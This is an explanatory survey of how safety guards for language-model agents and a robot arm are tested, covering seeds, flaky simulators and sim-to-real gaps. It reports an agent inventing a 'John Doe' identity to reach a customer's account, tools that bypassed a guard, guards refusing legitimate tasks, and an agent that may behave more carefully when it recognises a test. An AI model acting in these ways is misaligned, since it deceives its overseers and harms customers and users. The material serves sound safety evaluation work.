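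After the main evaluation, the researchers looked for ways around the guard and found that some tools could produce a restricted effect without going through the relevant check. The guard had also accepted approvals without confirming who issued them. They fixed both faults, repeated the experiments, and added a test that tries to produce the forbidden effect with every tool capable of it. The test passes only if the guard refuses every time. They don't claim to have found every gap.

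Kekatos and colleagues conclude that completeness depends on the set of tools, not the rules. Each tool can add a way to reach an outcome that the rules forbid. A proof about the rules can't show that every tool passes through the check, and a developer can break the guarantee by adding a tool without changing any rule. For the arm, the equivalent test would run every command that can move any part of the machine, including the elbow and the base, with a simulated person in the way. The developer would have to extend the test whenever someone adds a command.

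### Blocked actions and safe completion

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out a guard that refuses every action. Safe completion, the share of tasks that an agent finishes correctly without a violation, is a better measure of whether the agent is both safe and useful.

In Park and colleagues' spatial tasks with a moving obstacle, the unfiltered arm finished 86.5% of runs, but only 14.5% without a collision. With the updated filter, it finished 66.5% of runs, and 54.5% without a collision.

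Sah and colleagues found much worse results for language-model agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same language model also acted as a verifier, checking each action. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet the rate of safe completion was below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues cite this as evidence that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure safe completion, but rate its certainty "Very Low" because it comes from one unreplicated study.

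The verifier didn't cause the low rate, since safe completion was between 0% and 2.6% without it and between 0% and 5.3% with it. The agents used two fairly small models, which struggled with the tasks either way. On a different test, in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the newer models GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 met every condition in 61% to 66% of cases, but that test didn't compare agents with and without a guard.

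The 94% comes from the shop tasks, where the larger model completed about 21% of tasks, nearly all with a violation. Most of these violations involved invented customer or order details. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with a made-up postcode and gained access to an account. The verifier was instructed to approve searches for a customer's identity, so it would have been unlikely to stop this search. One of the four premises, that the guard's rule captures the hazard, did not hold.

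Reddy and colleagues found that a guard can also help an agent finish its tasks. They tested an agent on simulated airline requests, using booking tools that carry out any correctly written command, even one that breaks the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. They added four short programs that check each proposed change against the booking records and refuse it if it breaks a rule. If the agent tries to cancel an ineligible ticket, for example, the refusal prevents the mistake and gives the agent a chance to respond correctly.

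Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right in all 161 of its refusals, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42. In a shop simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules, the extra checks brought no gain.

These results don't contradict those of Sah and colleagues, because the two studies define success differently. Reddy and colleagues count a task as successful if the final records are correct. Sah and colleagues' measure of safe completion also requires the agent to follow the rules along the way, so some of the successes counted in the 42.0% might not meet it. A refusal helps only if the agent can find a permitted alternative. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into refusals and failed all five attempts.

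### The cost of refusals

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) compared two guards that each blocked all 50 attacks of one type, but one of them also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. In Kekatos and colleagues' trial with a language model, the guard refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there were no hostile instructions and 2.4 when there were.

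Guards refuse some actions because they check more than necessary. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, consider agents that act on records that may change between the check and the action. A guard can refuse whenever the record has changed at all, or it can recheck only the facts that decide whether the action is safe. With the second method, a harmless update doesn't block the action. Similarly, if someone moves at the far end of the room, the arm's guard doesn't need to cancel the errand as long as it rechecks the arm's path.

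*Kairos* argues that a guard which must immediately allow or refuse an action will sometimes be wrong, because it can't know exactly what the user intended. The guard it proposes therefore holds back an action's effects until it can decide. This works for an email, but a robot arm halfway through handing over a mug can't postpone the effects of its motion. Stopping has consequences too. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that can't continue has to put down a mug, which requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. A test of the arm's guard should therefore include what happens after each refusal, and count spilled coffee as well as strikes.

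## What do fixed random seeds make reproducible?

Developers often publish the random seeds behind a simulated test so that other people can repeat it. If a robot arm strikes nobody in 1,000 runs and a second team gets the same result from the same seeds, that team has confirmed the developer's records. Its runs were copies of the developer's, so they add no new evidence about the arm.

### From a seed to an errand

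A simulator gets its "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns each number into the next. A toy version is

next number = (5 × current number + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The seed is the number the formula starts from. A seed of 7 always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, while a seed of 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Real generators use much larger numbers and better formulas, but they are just as predictable. The simulator might use the first number to place the mug and the second to decide when somebody stands up, so the same seed and program always produce the same errand.

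A small change to the program can break this link. If the developer adds a random flicker to the lights, the flicker uses up one number, so every later event gets a different number from before and seed 7 produces a different errand. Something similar may explain why Qin and colleagues' complete guard detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action in one experiment and 58.5% in another, although both used the same five-seed procedure.

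### Repeating a run and repeating a finding

Publishing random seeds helps only with repeating the same run. A result can also be called "reproducible" because fresh seeds give about the same failure rate, or because another team gets about the same rate from a simulator it built independently. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, blame confusion over such terms for worsening the field's reproducibility crisis. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019) argues that researchers can build unreproducible findings on perfectly reproducible methods.

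Suppose the arm misses a hand by a centimetre with seed 7. A deterministic simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the arm will also miss by a centimetre in each of 100 reruns. The usual formula would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate after 100 clean runs, but the developer has tested only one errand, which gives an upper bound of 95%.

Fresh seeds produce new errands, so they add evidence about the failure rate in that simulator. An independently built simulator can expose mistakes in the first one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method for running driving tests in two simulators and giving more weight to the results on which they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams made the same assumption, for example by taking their walking speeds from the same study of healthy adults.

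### What seeds are good for

Seeds are most useful for debugging. If run 734 ends in a strike, the developer can replay it and see whether the planner, the guard or the simulator caused it. After a repair, the same run serves as a regression test to check that the fault hasn't returned. The developer should save the full scenario as well as the seed, in case a later change to the program makes the same seed produce a different scenario.

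An auditor can also use seeds to check a developer's records without repeating the whole test. If the auditor reruns 59 randomly chosen runs and every result matches, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong.

Seeds also make comparisons more precise. When two versions of the arm face the same errands, an unusually hard set of errands counts against both, so some of the luck cancels out. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. For two results A and B,

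Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, a measure of how much a result varies from run to run. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and B tend to be high in the same runs and zero when they are unrelated.

Suppose the old arm strikes someone in 2% of errands and the new one in 1%. If each run scores 1 for a strike and 0 otherwise, the variances are 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference is their sum, 0.0295. Over 1,000 runs of each arm, the standard error is √(0.0295/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss the real difference of one percentage point.

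With shared seeds, the new arm might strike only in errands where the old one also does. In that case, the covariance is 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.0099. The standard error is then 0.31 percentage points, less than a third of the real difference. With separate seeds, the developer would need about 3,000 runs of each arm for the same precision.

The gain is smaller if the two versions fail in unrelated errands. It can also disappear if the two runs stop using the same random numbers for the same events. For example, if the new arm uses fewer numbers per errand, the people in the room will soon behave differently, so the developer should give the people and the arm separate generators.

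In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) show how much pairing can help with a language-model agent. Their agent carries out orders in a scripted world where paths close and prices change, and they compared methods for deciding when it should recheck its beliefs. For each seed, they ran both methods on the same machine. Over five seeds, the new method succeeded in 71.9% of the relevant steps and a simpler one in 61.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is 8.6 to 11.4 points. Without pairing, it would be roughly 6.9 to 13.1 points, so the two methods' success rates must have had a correlation of almost 0.9 across seeds.

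### When the same seed gives a different run

A fixed seed reproduces the random numbers, but for a run to repeat, the computer also has to do its calculations in the same order and at the same simulated times. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that seeds and deterministic physics should in theory guarantee identical runs, but that several common simulators fall well short of this.

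Many driving simulators use game engines, which alternate between updating the physics and drawing the picture. The engines divide this work into threads, and the operating system decides when each thread runs. On a busy computer, other work can delay or reorder these steps, so a car can end up in a slightly different place from one run to the next.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction, held the physics time step at 0.05 seconds, repeated each of six tests 1,000 times, and varied how busy the computer was. The figures below are the largest standard deviations in any car's or pedestrian's position at any moment.

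| Test | All runs | Load of 75% or less, data after any collision removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Chance and colleagues recommend limiting the computer's load and ending each run at the first collision. A tester who does this can count how many errands end in a strike, but can't find out whether the arm goes on to hit a second person. In one test, a car not involved in the collision began to vary from run to run about five seconds after the impact.

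Rare differences between repeated runs are easy to miss. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. If three runs in 1,000 stray, a developer who repeats a run only 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no differences this large.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, after controlling the driving system's own randomness. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations changed between repeats. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck, and sometimes collided with one or more vehicles. The true share is probably higher, because a scenario that ends differently in one run out of 20 would show no difference over ten repeats 60% of the time. They found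 no such differences in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, so the problem isn't inherent in simulation.

A test is flaky if it can pass or fail when nothing in it has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky tests were common across two driving simulators. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes them from its dataset. Excluding flaky tests is reasonable when building a dataset but risky when estimating a failure rate. An errand in which the arm sometimes strikes a hand and sometimes just misses it would be flaky, and excluding it would leave a real danger out of the estimate.

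### When the planner gives a different answer

Language models add another source of variation. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that the rounding is repeatable if the order stays the same. But graphics processors split long sums into parts that they calculate at the same time, and the split can vary.

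Many developers set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next piece of text, and expect the same answer every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why commercial services still give varying answers. Its main conclusion, quoted on the blog of the programmer Willison (2025), is that answers usually vary because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the probabilities it computes. If the robot's planner finds "left" and "right" almost equally probable, other customers' requests could therefore change which way the arm reaches.

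The differences can grow as the answer gets longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of graphics processors or their version could significantly change a model's answers. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought.

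Thinking Machines Lab solves this by doing the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's post. This version also accepts a seed for each request, so answers are repeatable even when the model chooses its words at random.

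A developer who uses a model on another company's servers usually can't install this fix, but can record every answer the model gives and replay it. The recording is enough to examine a strike, but it is less useful for testing a new guard, because once the guard changes a motion, the next recorded answer no longer matches the situation.

Wu and colleagues note that their seeds reproduce the world, including when each path closes, but not the exact results of a run, because the model's servers are nondeterministic. They therefore base their claims on differences across seeds and never on a single run. At the start of each run, they record a fingerprint of its code, task list, schedule of changes and seed, and they compare runs only if the fingerprints match.

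### An effect size of 43

Qin and colleagues tested their guard with five seeds and 200 trials per seed. They report an effect size of 43.3 for detecting violations during an action, when the conventional threshold for a "large" effect is 0.8. Their measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. The guard detected 61.3% of violations, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds. Of the five alternatives they compared it with, one detected 35.1%, for an effect size of 16.4. The other four detected 0% for every seed, because they had no way to detect any. For those four, this gives

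d = 0.613 / √((0.020² + 0²)/2) = 43.3

The value of d is so large because it is calculated from the spread between seed averages, which vary less when each seed has more trials. With 20,000 trials per seed, the spread would shrink about tenfold and d would exceed 400, although the guard would be no better. If the calculation used the spread between individual violations, d would be about 1.8.

The paper also reports a Wilcoxon test, which compares the guards seed by seed. If two guards were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any given seed, so the chance of the new guard doing better on all five would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 0.031. As the paper acknowledges, this is the smallest one-sided p-value possible with five seeds. A two-sided test would give 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value adds no information to the comparisons with the four alternatives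 that couldn't detect violations.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a spread across seeds below 2.1 points for its three main measures, but its tables show 2.7 points for intercepting unauthorized actions and 3.0 for recovering from failures. It also reports a t-value (a difference divided by its standard error) of 76.47 for following the rules during recovery. The tables show 100% for one guard and 0% for the other with no spread in either, so calculating t would mean dividing by zero. For detecting violations, the t-value of 32.75 implies a spread of 4.2 points, about twice the published 2.0. These errors don't change which guard did better, but they make the paper's claims about precision unreliable.

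Even a correct spread across seeds would measure only sampling noise within one simulator. Every seed used the same detection probabilities, which the researchers chose. If a real camera detected an approaching person 50% of the time instead of the assumed 90%, the results from all five seeds would be wrong in the same direction and still agree closely. Chance and colleagues call this the difference between precision, how closely repeated results agree, and accuracy, how close they are to the true value.

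### Finding a lucky seed

Publishing a seed can also make a lucky result look solid. If an arm strikes someone in 1% of errands, a seed that generates 200 errands has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of producing no strikes. A developer who tries 20 seeds has a 94% chance of finding at least one like this:

1 − (1 − 0.134)²⁰ = 0.94

Anyone who reruns the published seed will get the same perfect record.

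If an agent completes 200 errands without a strike, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%. If the developer picked the best of 20 seeds, the correct bound is 2.9%. Reporting all 20 seeds would be much more informative. At a true failure rate of 1%, the developer would expect about 40 strikes in 4,000 errands and could estimate the rate with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points.

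This can happen without any intention to mislead. A developer who always debugs with seed 42 will keep repairing the arm until it passes those 200 errands. The repairs may have made the arm safer in general, or they may have only fitted it to the mug's positions in those errands. Qin and colleagues used the seeds 42, 123, 456, 789 and 1024. These look like numbers people type out of habit, so the researchers probably didn't search through hundreds of seeds for a good result. But familiar seeds don't rule out adjusting the program until it does well on them.

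### Choosing and reporting seeds

Developers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the seeds and the analysis before the test. Before their main runs, Wu and colleagues wrote down nine quantities to measure, the range they expected for each, and how they would interpret a result outside it. Seven results fell within their ranges, and for the other two they adopted the weaker conclusions they had written in advance. They also set a rule beforehand for when to add seeds, since a researcher who can add them at any time may stop when the result looks good. In one part of the study, 1,016 matched pairs of results came from only 11 seeds, so they grouped the pairs by seed because results from the same simulated world aren't independent.

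For a safety claim, someone other than the developer should choose the final seeds, after the developer has frozen the arm's software, the guard and the simulator. These held-out seeds test whether the repairs work on errands the developer has never seen. If the arm strikes someone in these tests and the developer fixes the cause, those seeds become development seeds, and the next version needs new ones.

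The developer should report the results for every seed, along with the software versions, the hardware and the planner's recorded outputs. Rerunning a sample of the seeds would show how often runs with the same seed end differently. The developer should also report the runs in which the simulator crashed. If the physics engine tends to crash when two objects collide, leaving those runs out could remove the collisions the test was meant to find.

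## How well do simulated results carry over to physical systems?

Many simulated results carry over to the physical machine, but not reliably enough to replace physical tests. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a small self-driving car with its simulated copy while distorting the camera images. The simulated car stayed on the track in 86 of these tests, but the physical car left it in 25 of those 86 (29%).

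Running the same scenarios on the simulated and the physical robot arm can reveal a simulation-to-reality gap but not a distribution shift, because both arms are tested only in situations that the simulator generates.

### How the physical arm differs

A simulator may give a mug one fixed friction value, while a real mug can be wet or greasy. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested how much such errors matter. They built SIMPLER, a simulated version of two real robot set-ups, and ran the same control models in the simulator and on the robots. For a task in which the robot had to pick up an empty drink can, they varied the can's simulated mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction coefficient from 0.25 to 2. The correlation between simulated and real success rates stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. This suggests that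 such errors matter little when testing how well a robot grasps light, rigid objects. The study measured only whether robots completed their tasks, so its results can't be used to estimate how hard the arm would hit a person.

Errors in how the joints respond to commands mattered more. When Li, Hsu and colleagues copied the stiffness and damping values from the real robot's controller, the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path and missed the can. They then replayed recorded commands and adjusted both values until the simulated motion matched the recording.

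A simulation matched to recordings of a robot reflects the robot's condition on the day of the recording. Gears later loosen, gripper pads wear smooth and batteries run down, but the simulated robot stays the same unless someone models these changes. Stocco and colleagues recharged their car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because lower voltages made it drive worse. Their results therefore don't cover the effects of a low battery, which a hospital robot could experience on every shift.

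Small differences in the camera image can also matter. One control model, Octo-Base, never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of attempts with one version recoloured to match the real arm. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, and that of another model, RT-1-X, fell from 76% to 52%. A hospital could cause a similar change by putting a protective sleeve on its robot.

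Simulators also often handle time poorly. Stocco and colleagues report that their simulator did not model the lag between a steering decision and the response of the car's mechanical parts. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that current household simulators lack the accurate timing needed to check rules with deadlines and the detailed physics needed for hazards such as exposure to heat. Their framework for testing household robots, *SENTINEL*, therefore tests only rules that the simulators can support. A robot could pass all of those tests even if no one had checked whether it turns off the stove within ten minutes.

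People are harder to simulate than motors. Visitors in the developer's simulator follow a program, but visitors in the hospital may keep their distance from the arm on its first day and lean across it a month later because it has always stopped before. The arm's good record, which depended on visitors being cautious, would then have made them less cautious.

The mix of errands can change for a similar reason. If nurses find the arm useful mainly when they are busy, they will send it out most often when the corridors are full, while the simulator may mostly sample errands with quiet corridors.

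### How small errors grow

The arm's planner chooses each motion from the latest camera image, and each motion changes the next image. If the gripper ends up two millimetres to the left of where the simulator would put it, the planner sees a slightly different scene and may choose a different motion. A simple model of this feedback is

next error = a × current error + b

where b is the new error added at each step and a is the fraction of the old error that remains. Suppose b is 1 millimetre and the arm starts with no error. If feedback removes 5% of the error at each step, a is 0.95. The error reaches about 18 millimetres after 50 steps and never exceeds 20. If feedback instead increases the error by 5% at each step, a is 1.05, and the error reaches 21 centimetres after 50 steps. At 20 steps a second, that takes two and a half seconds.

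A simulator's inaccuracies can be harmless if the controller uses feedback to correct errors, but they can make the simulator useless if the feedback amplifies them. Contact makes the problem worse, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a robot arm touches a person's hand, and everything after that moment may differ.

Stocco and colleagues found a gap between simulated and physical cars in ordinary driving. The distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the road differed. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often. A developer who compared only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. The simulator may not account for the whole difference, though, because the researchers trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars.

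### A bound on the difference

There is a general limit on how far apart the real and simulated failure rates can be. It uses the total variation distance, which compares two probability distributions by finding the event on which they disagree most:

TV = the largest value of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)| over all events A

Here A can be anything that might happen in a run, such as "the arm drops the mug" or "the errand takes over a minute". A strike is one of these events, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than the maximum:

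|real failure rate − simulated failure rate| ≤ TV

Suppose the simulated failure rate is below 0.3%, as 1,000 clean runs suggest, and the distance between simulated and real outcomes is 2%. The real failure rate could then be as high as 2.3%. At 200 errands a day, that is up to 4.6 strikes a day, compared with up to 0.6 for the simulated arm. The real rate would reach 2.3% only if the entire 2% difference consisted of extra strikes, and it could also be zero.

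Feedback affects this distance too. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the distributions of the physical and simulated arms' next states are at most 0.01% apart. A one-minute errand at 20 steps a second has 1,200 steps, so the distance for the whole errand can be as large as

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,200 = 11%

A simulator that is almost perfect at each step can therefore give a weak guarantee for a whole errand. The same calculation gives only 1.6% for eight seconds, so short clips, such as those in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, are an easier test of a simulator than a full errand.

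Developers rarely know the total variation distance, partly because it depends on what they record. If a speck of dust on the lens appears in every real camera image and in no simulated one, the probability of seeing the speck is 1 in reality and 0 in simulation. The distance is therefore 100%, and the bound allows any failure rate, even if the dust has no effect on the arm.

The developer can avoid this by recording only a summary of each run, such as how close the arm came to a person, which leaves out the dust. The bound still holds as long as the summary shows whether a strike occurred. But estimating the distance between the simulated and physical distributions of this summary takes many physical runs. Suppose the developer sorts the summaries into ten equally likely groups and compares 1,000 physical runs with an unlimited number of simulated ones. Even if the simulator were perfect,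 chance alone would produce an apparent distance of about 3.8% on average, nearly twice the 2% in the example.

As with paired tests, that many clean physical runs would give a 0.3% bound without a simulator. For most developers, the total variation bound is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to calculate a failure rate. To infer a real rate below 0.5% from a simulated rate of 0.3%, they would need to show that the total variation distance is at most 0.2%.

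### Driving tests repeated on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, recreated simulated scenarios on a test track in California. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

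About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven of the scenarios and repeated each several times on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator worked well for finding dangerous scenarios. Five of the eight track runs based on scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Randomly chosen scenarios would probably have produced far fewer unsafe runs.

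In the other two groups, 14 of the 15 runs were safe, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the runs had been a random, independent sample, the upper bound on the share of unsafe runs would be 28%, and they actually came from five scenarios that the researchers picked by hand.

The simulated distances also matched the track distances only roughly. In the one unsafe run of a "safe" scenario, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In one run of a "clearly safe" scenario, the distance was 2.79 metres instead of the simulated 5.45, only 29 centimetres outside the limit. Five track runs of another scenario gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

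Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore worked out the actual conditions of several track runs and simulated the runs again under those conditions. They measured the greatest mismatch between paths, counting a metre or a second as one unit. The track and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4. They suggest that the simulator may have modelled a slight uphill slope poorly, and they concluded that it was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

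Two runs of the same scenario can also be unsafe for different reasons. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it appeared to switch between giving way and driving on. A developer who fixed only the fault seen in the simulator could leave the other one in place.

Stocco and colleagues ran many more matched tests with a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three types of neural network each drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and on the physical car. The researchers then degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They scored each failure by whether the car got back onto the track and how early it had gone wrong.

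| Change to the images | Tests in each world | Equally severe | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 285 | 165 | 76 | 44 |
| Adversarial attacks | 36 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

The simulator overestimated the physical cars' performance under some disturbances and underestimated it under others. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 tests and the physical cars only 7. With reduced image quality, from heavy compression for example, the simulated cars completed 30 of 45 tests and the physical cars 35. A developer therefore can't correct a simulator's results by adding one fixed safety margin.

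Stocco and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that developers could test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. They based it on finding no attack that was worse on the physical car, but in 12 of the 36 tests the simulated car already had the worst possible score, so the physical car could not have done worse. Even if the other 24 tests were independent, they would only put an upper bound of 12% on the share of attacks that are worse on the physical car.

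They also proposed a way to reduce physical testing. Of the 86 tests that the simulated cars had passed, they would physically repeat only those in which the network had been relatively uncertain in simulation. This would have avoided 44 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. The other four failures were among the skipped tests, 9% of which would therefore have failed. That rate may be acceptable when looking for bugs, but not when claiming that the cars are safe in the skipped tests.

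Both driving studies are dated. Fremont and colleagues used a January 2019 version of Apollo, and the small cars ran much simpler networks than current driving systems do, so the studies' percentages don't measure today's simulators. The studies also provide little evidence about how people behave, since one used a dummy that moved in a straight line and the other had no traffic.

### Ranking robots and predicting their failure rates

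Researchers who study robot arms mostly test whether a simulator ranks control models in the right order, not whether it predicts the failure rate that a hospital needs to know. Li, Hsu and colleagues aimed to get the ranking right and said they did not expect simulated success rates to match real ones exactly.

Their results show how much simulated and physical results can differ. They tested the drink-can task on the real robot and in two physics simulators, SAPIEN and Isaac Sim, and averaged the simulated results over different backgrounds, lighting and tables.

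| Control model | Real robot | SAPIEN | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 90% | 41% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92% | 81% | 44% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 49% | 38% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 1% | 2% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 2% | 4% |

Results in Isaac Sim had a correlation of 0.973 with those on the real robot, yet the fully trained model succeeded less than half as often in Isaac Sim as in reality. In SAPIEN, the same model did slightly better than in reality. The real success rates come from 75 attempts per model, so chance could explain a difference of five percentage points but not one of 44.

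Simulated and real failure rates can correlate perfectly even when the simulated rates are far too low, because correlation measures only how closely the results follow a straight line. If every robot arm struck people ten times as often in reality as in the simulator, the correlation would be 1. A developer could use this simulator to choose the safest arm, but would underestimate its failure rate tenfold.

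To judge ranking more directly, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For two models i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The measure averages each model's largest violation across all the models. Suppose three models have real success rates of 90%, 85% and 40%. If a simulator swaps the top two, the result is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the result is 0.30, because that mistake could lead a developer to choose a much worse model. Like correlation, this measure ignores absolute rates, so the simulator with a tenfold error would get a perfect score of 0.

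Ranking is also easier when the models differ greatly. With the preferred version of SIMPLER, which matches the simulated images to real ones, simulated and real results on the drink-can task had a correlation of 0.976 across six models, including one from the very start of training. Among the four models that succeeded at least 75% of the time on the real robot, the correlation falls to about 0.62, and the model that ranked first in simulation came third in reality. The real order of these four is uncertain, since each was tested 75 times. Developers comparing robots for use near people will usually have candidates that all perform well, so the lower correlation is more relevant to them.

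Later comparisons have been less favourable to SIMPLER. In *AutoEval* (2025), automated tests on real robot arms matched human-run tests better than SIMPLER's simulations did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. It compared three simulators with a real robot on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. SIMPLER's average correlation with the real results was 0.40, compared with 0.92 in one of the original study's main comparisons. This was not a replication, since the robot, tasks and models were all different, but it shows that a simulator's good record on one set of tasks may not extend to another.

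The 2026 study also measured which changes hurt the models most. For each model, it scored the kinds of change from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful), then averaged the scores across models. The rank correlation in the table compares only the order of the models, and a value of 1 means the order was exactly right.

| Test environment | Average rank correlation with real robot | Harm from moved objects | Harm from unfamiliar objects |
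|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.67 | Not tested |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Real robot | – | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have concentrated on moved objects, but unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble in reality, as REALM correctly identified. A simulator that exaggerates one danger and understates another can lead a developer to build the wrong safeguard.

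The rank correlations are imprecise. With five models there are only 120 possible orders, and 14 of them have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the real order. A simulator that ordered the models at random would reach 0.7 in 12% of single comparisons. REALM's 0.70 is an average over four comparisons, which is better evidence than one, but all four used the same five models. The study also had only five real runs for each combination of model, task and type of change, so some of the real rankings may be wrong.

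Fine-tuning the models on a few demonstrations from the simulator raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse at showing which changes harm the models than it was with no fine-tuning, possibly because the models had overfitted to the simulated tasks. But a fine-tuned model is a new version of the agent, so its failure-free runs don't count towards a safety claim about the original.

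All of these robot studies measured success at tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers, but a success rate can hide danger. When Li, Hsu and colleagues tried the least-trained model on real drawers, the operators stopped after two attempts because they thought it might damage the robot, and the researchers recorded its success rate as 0%. In the simulator, the same model completed 14% of the drawer tasks, a score that gave no indication of possible damage. A matched test of the robot arm would have to record contact forces and distances from people as well as whether the mug arrived.

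### An agent that recognises a test

A language-model agent could also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Clues could include an artificial-looking room, patient names such as "Patient A", or an arm that starts every errand in the same place. If the planner has learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests, the simulated arm will be safer than the physical one even if the simulated physics is perfect.

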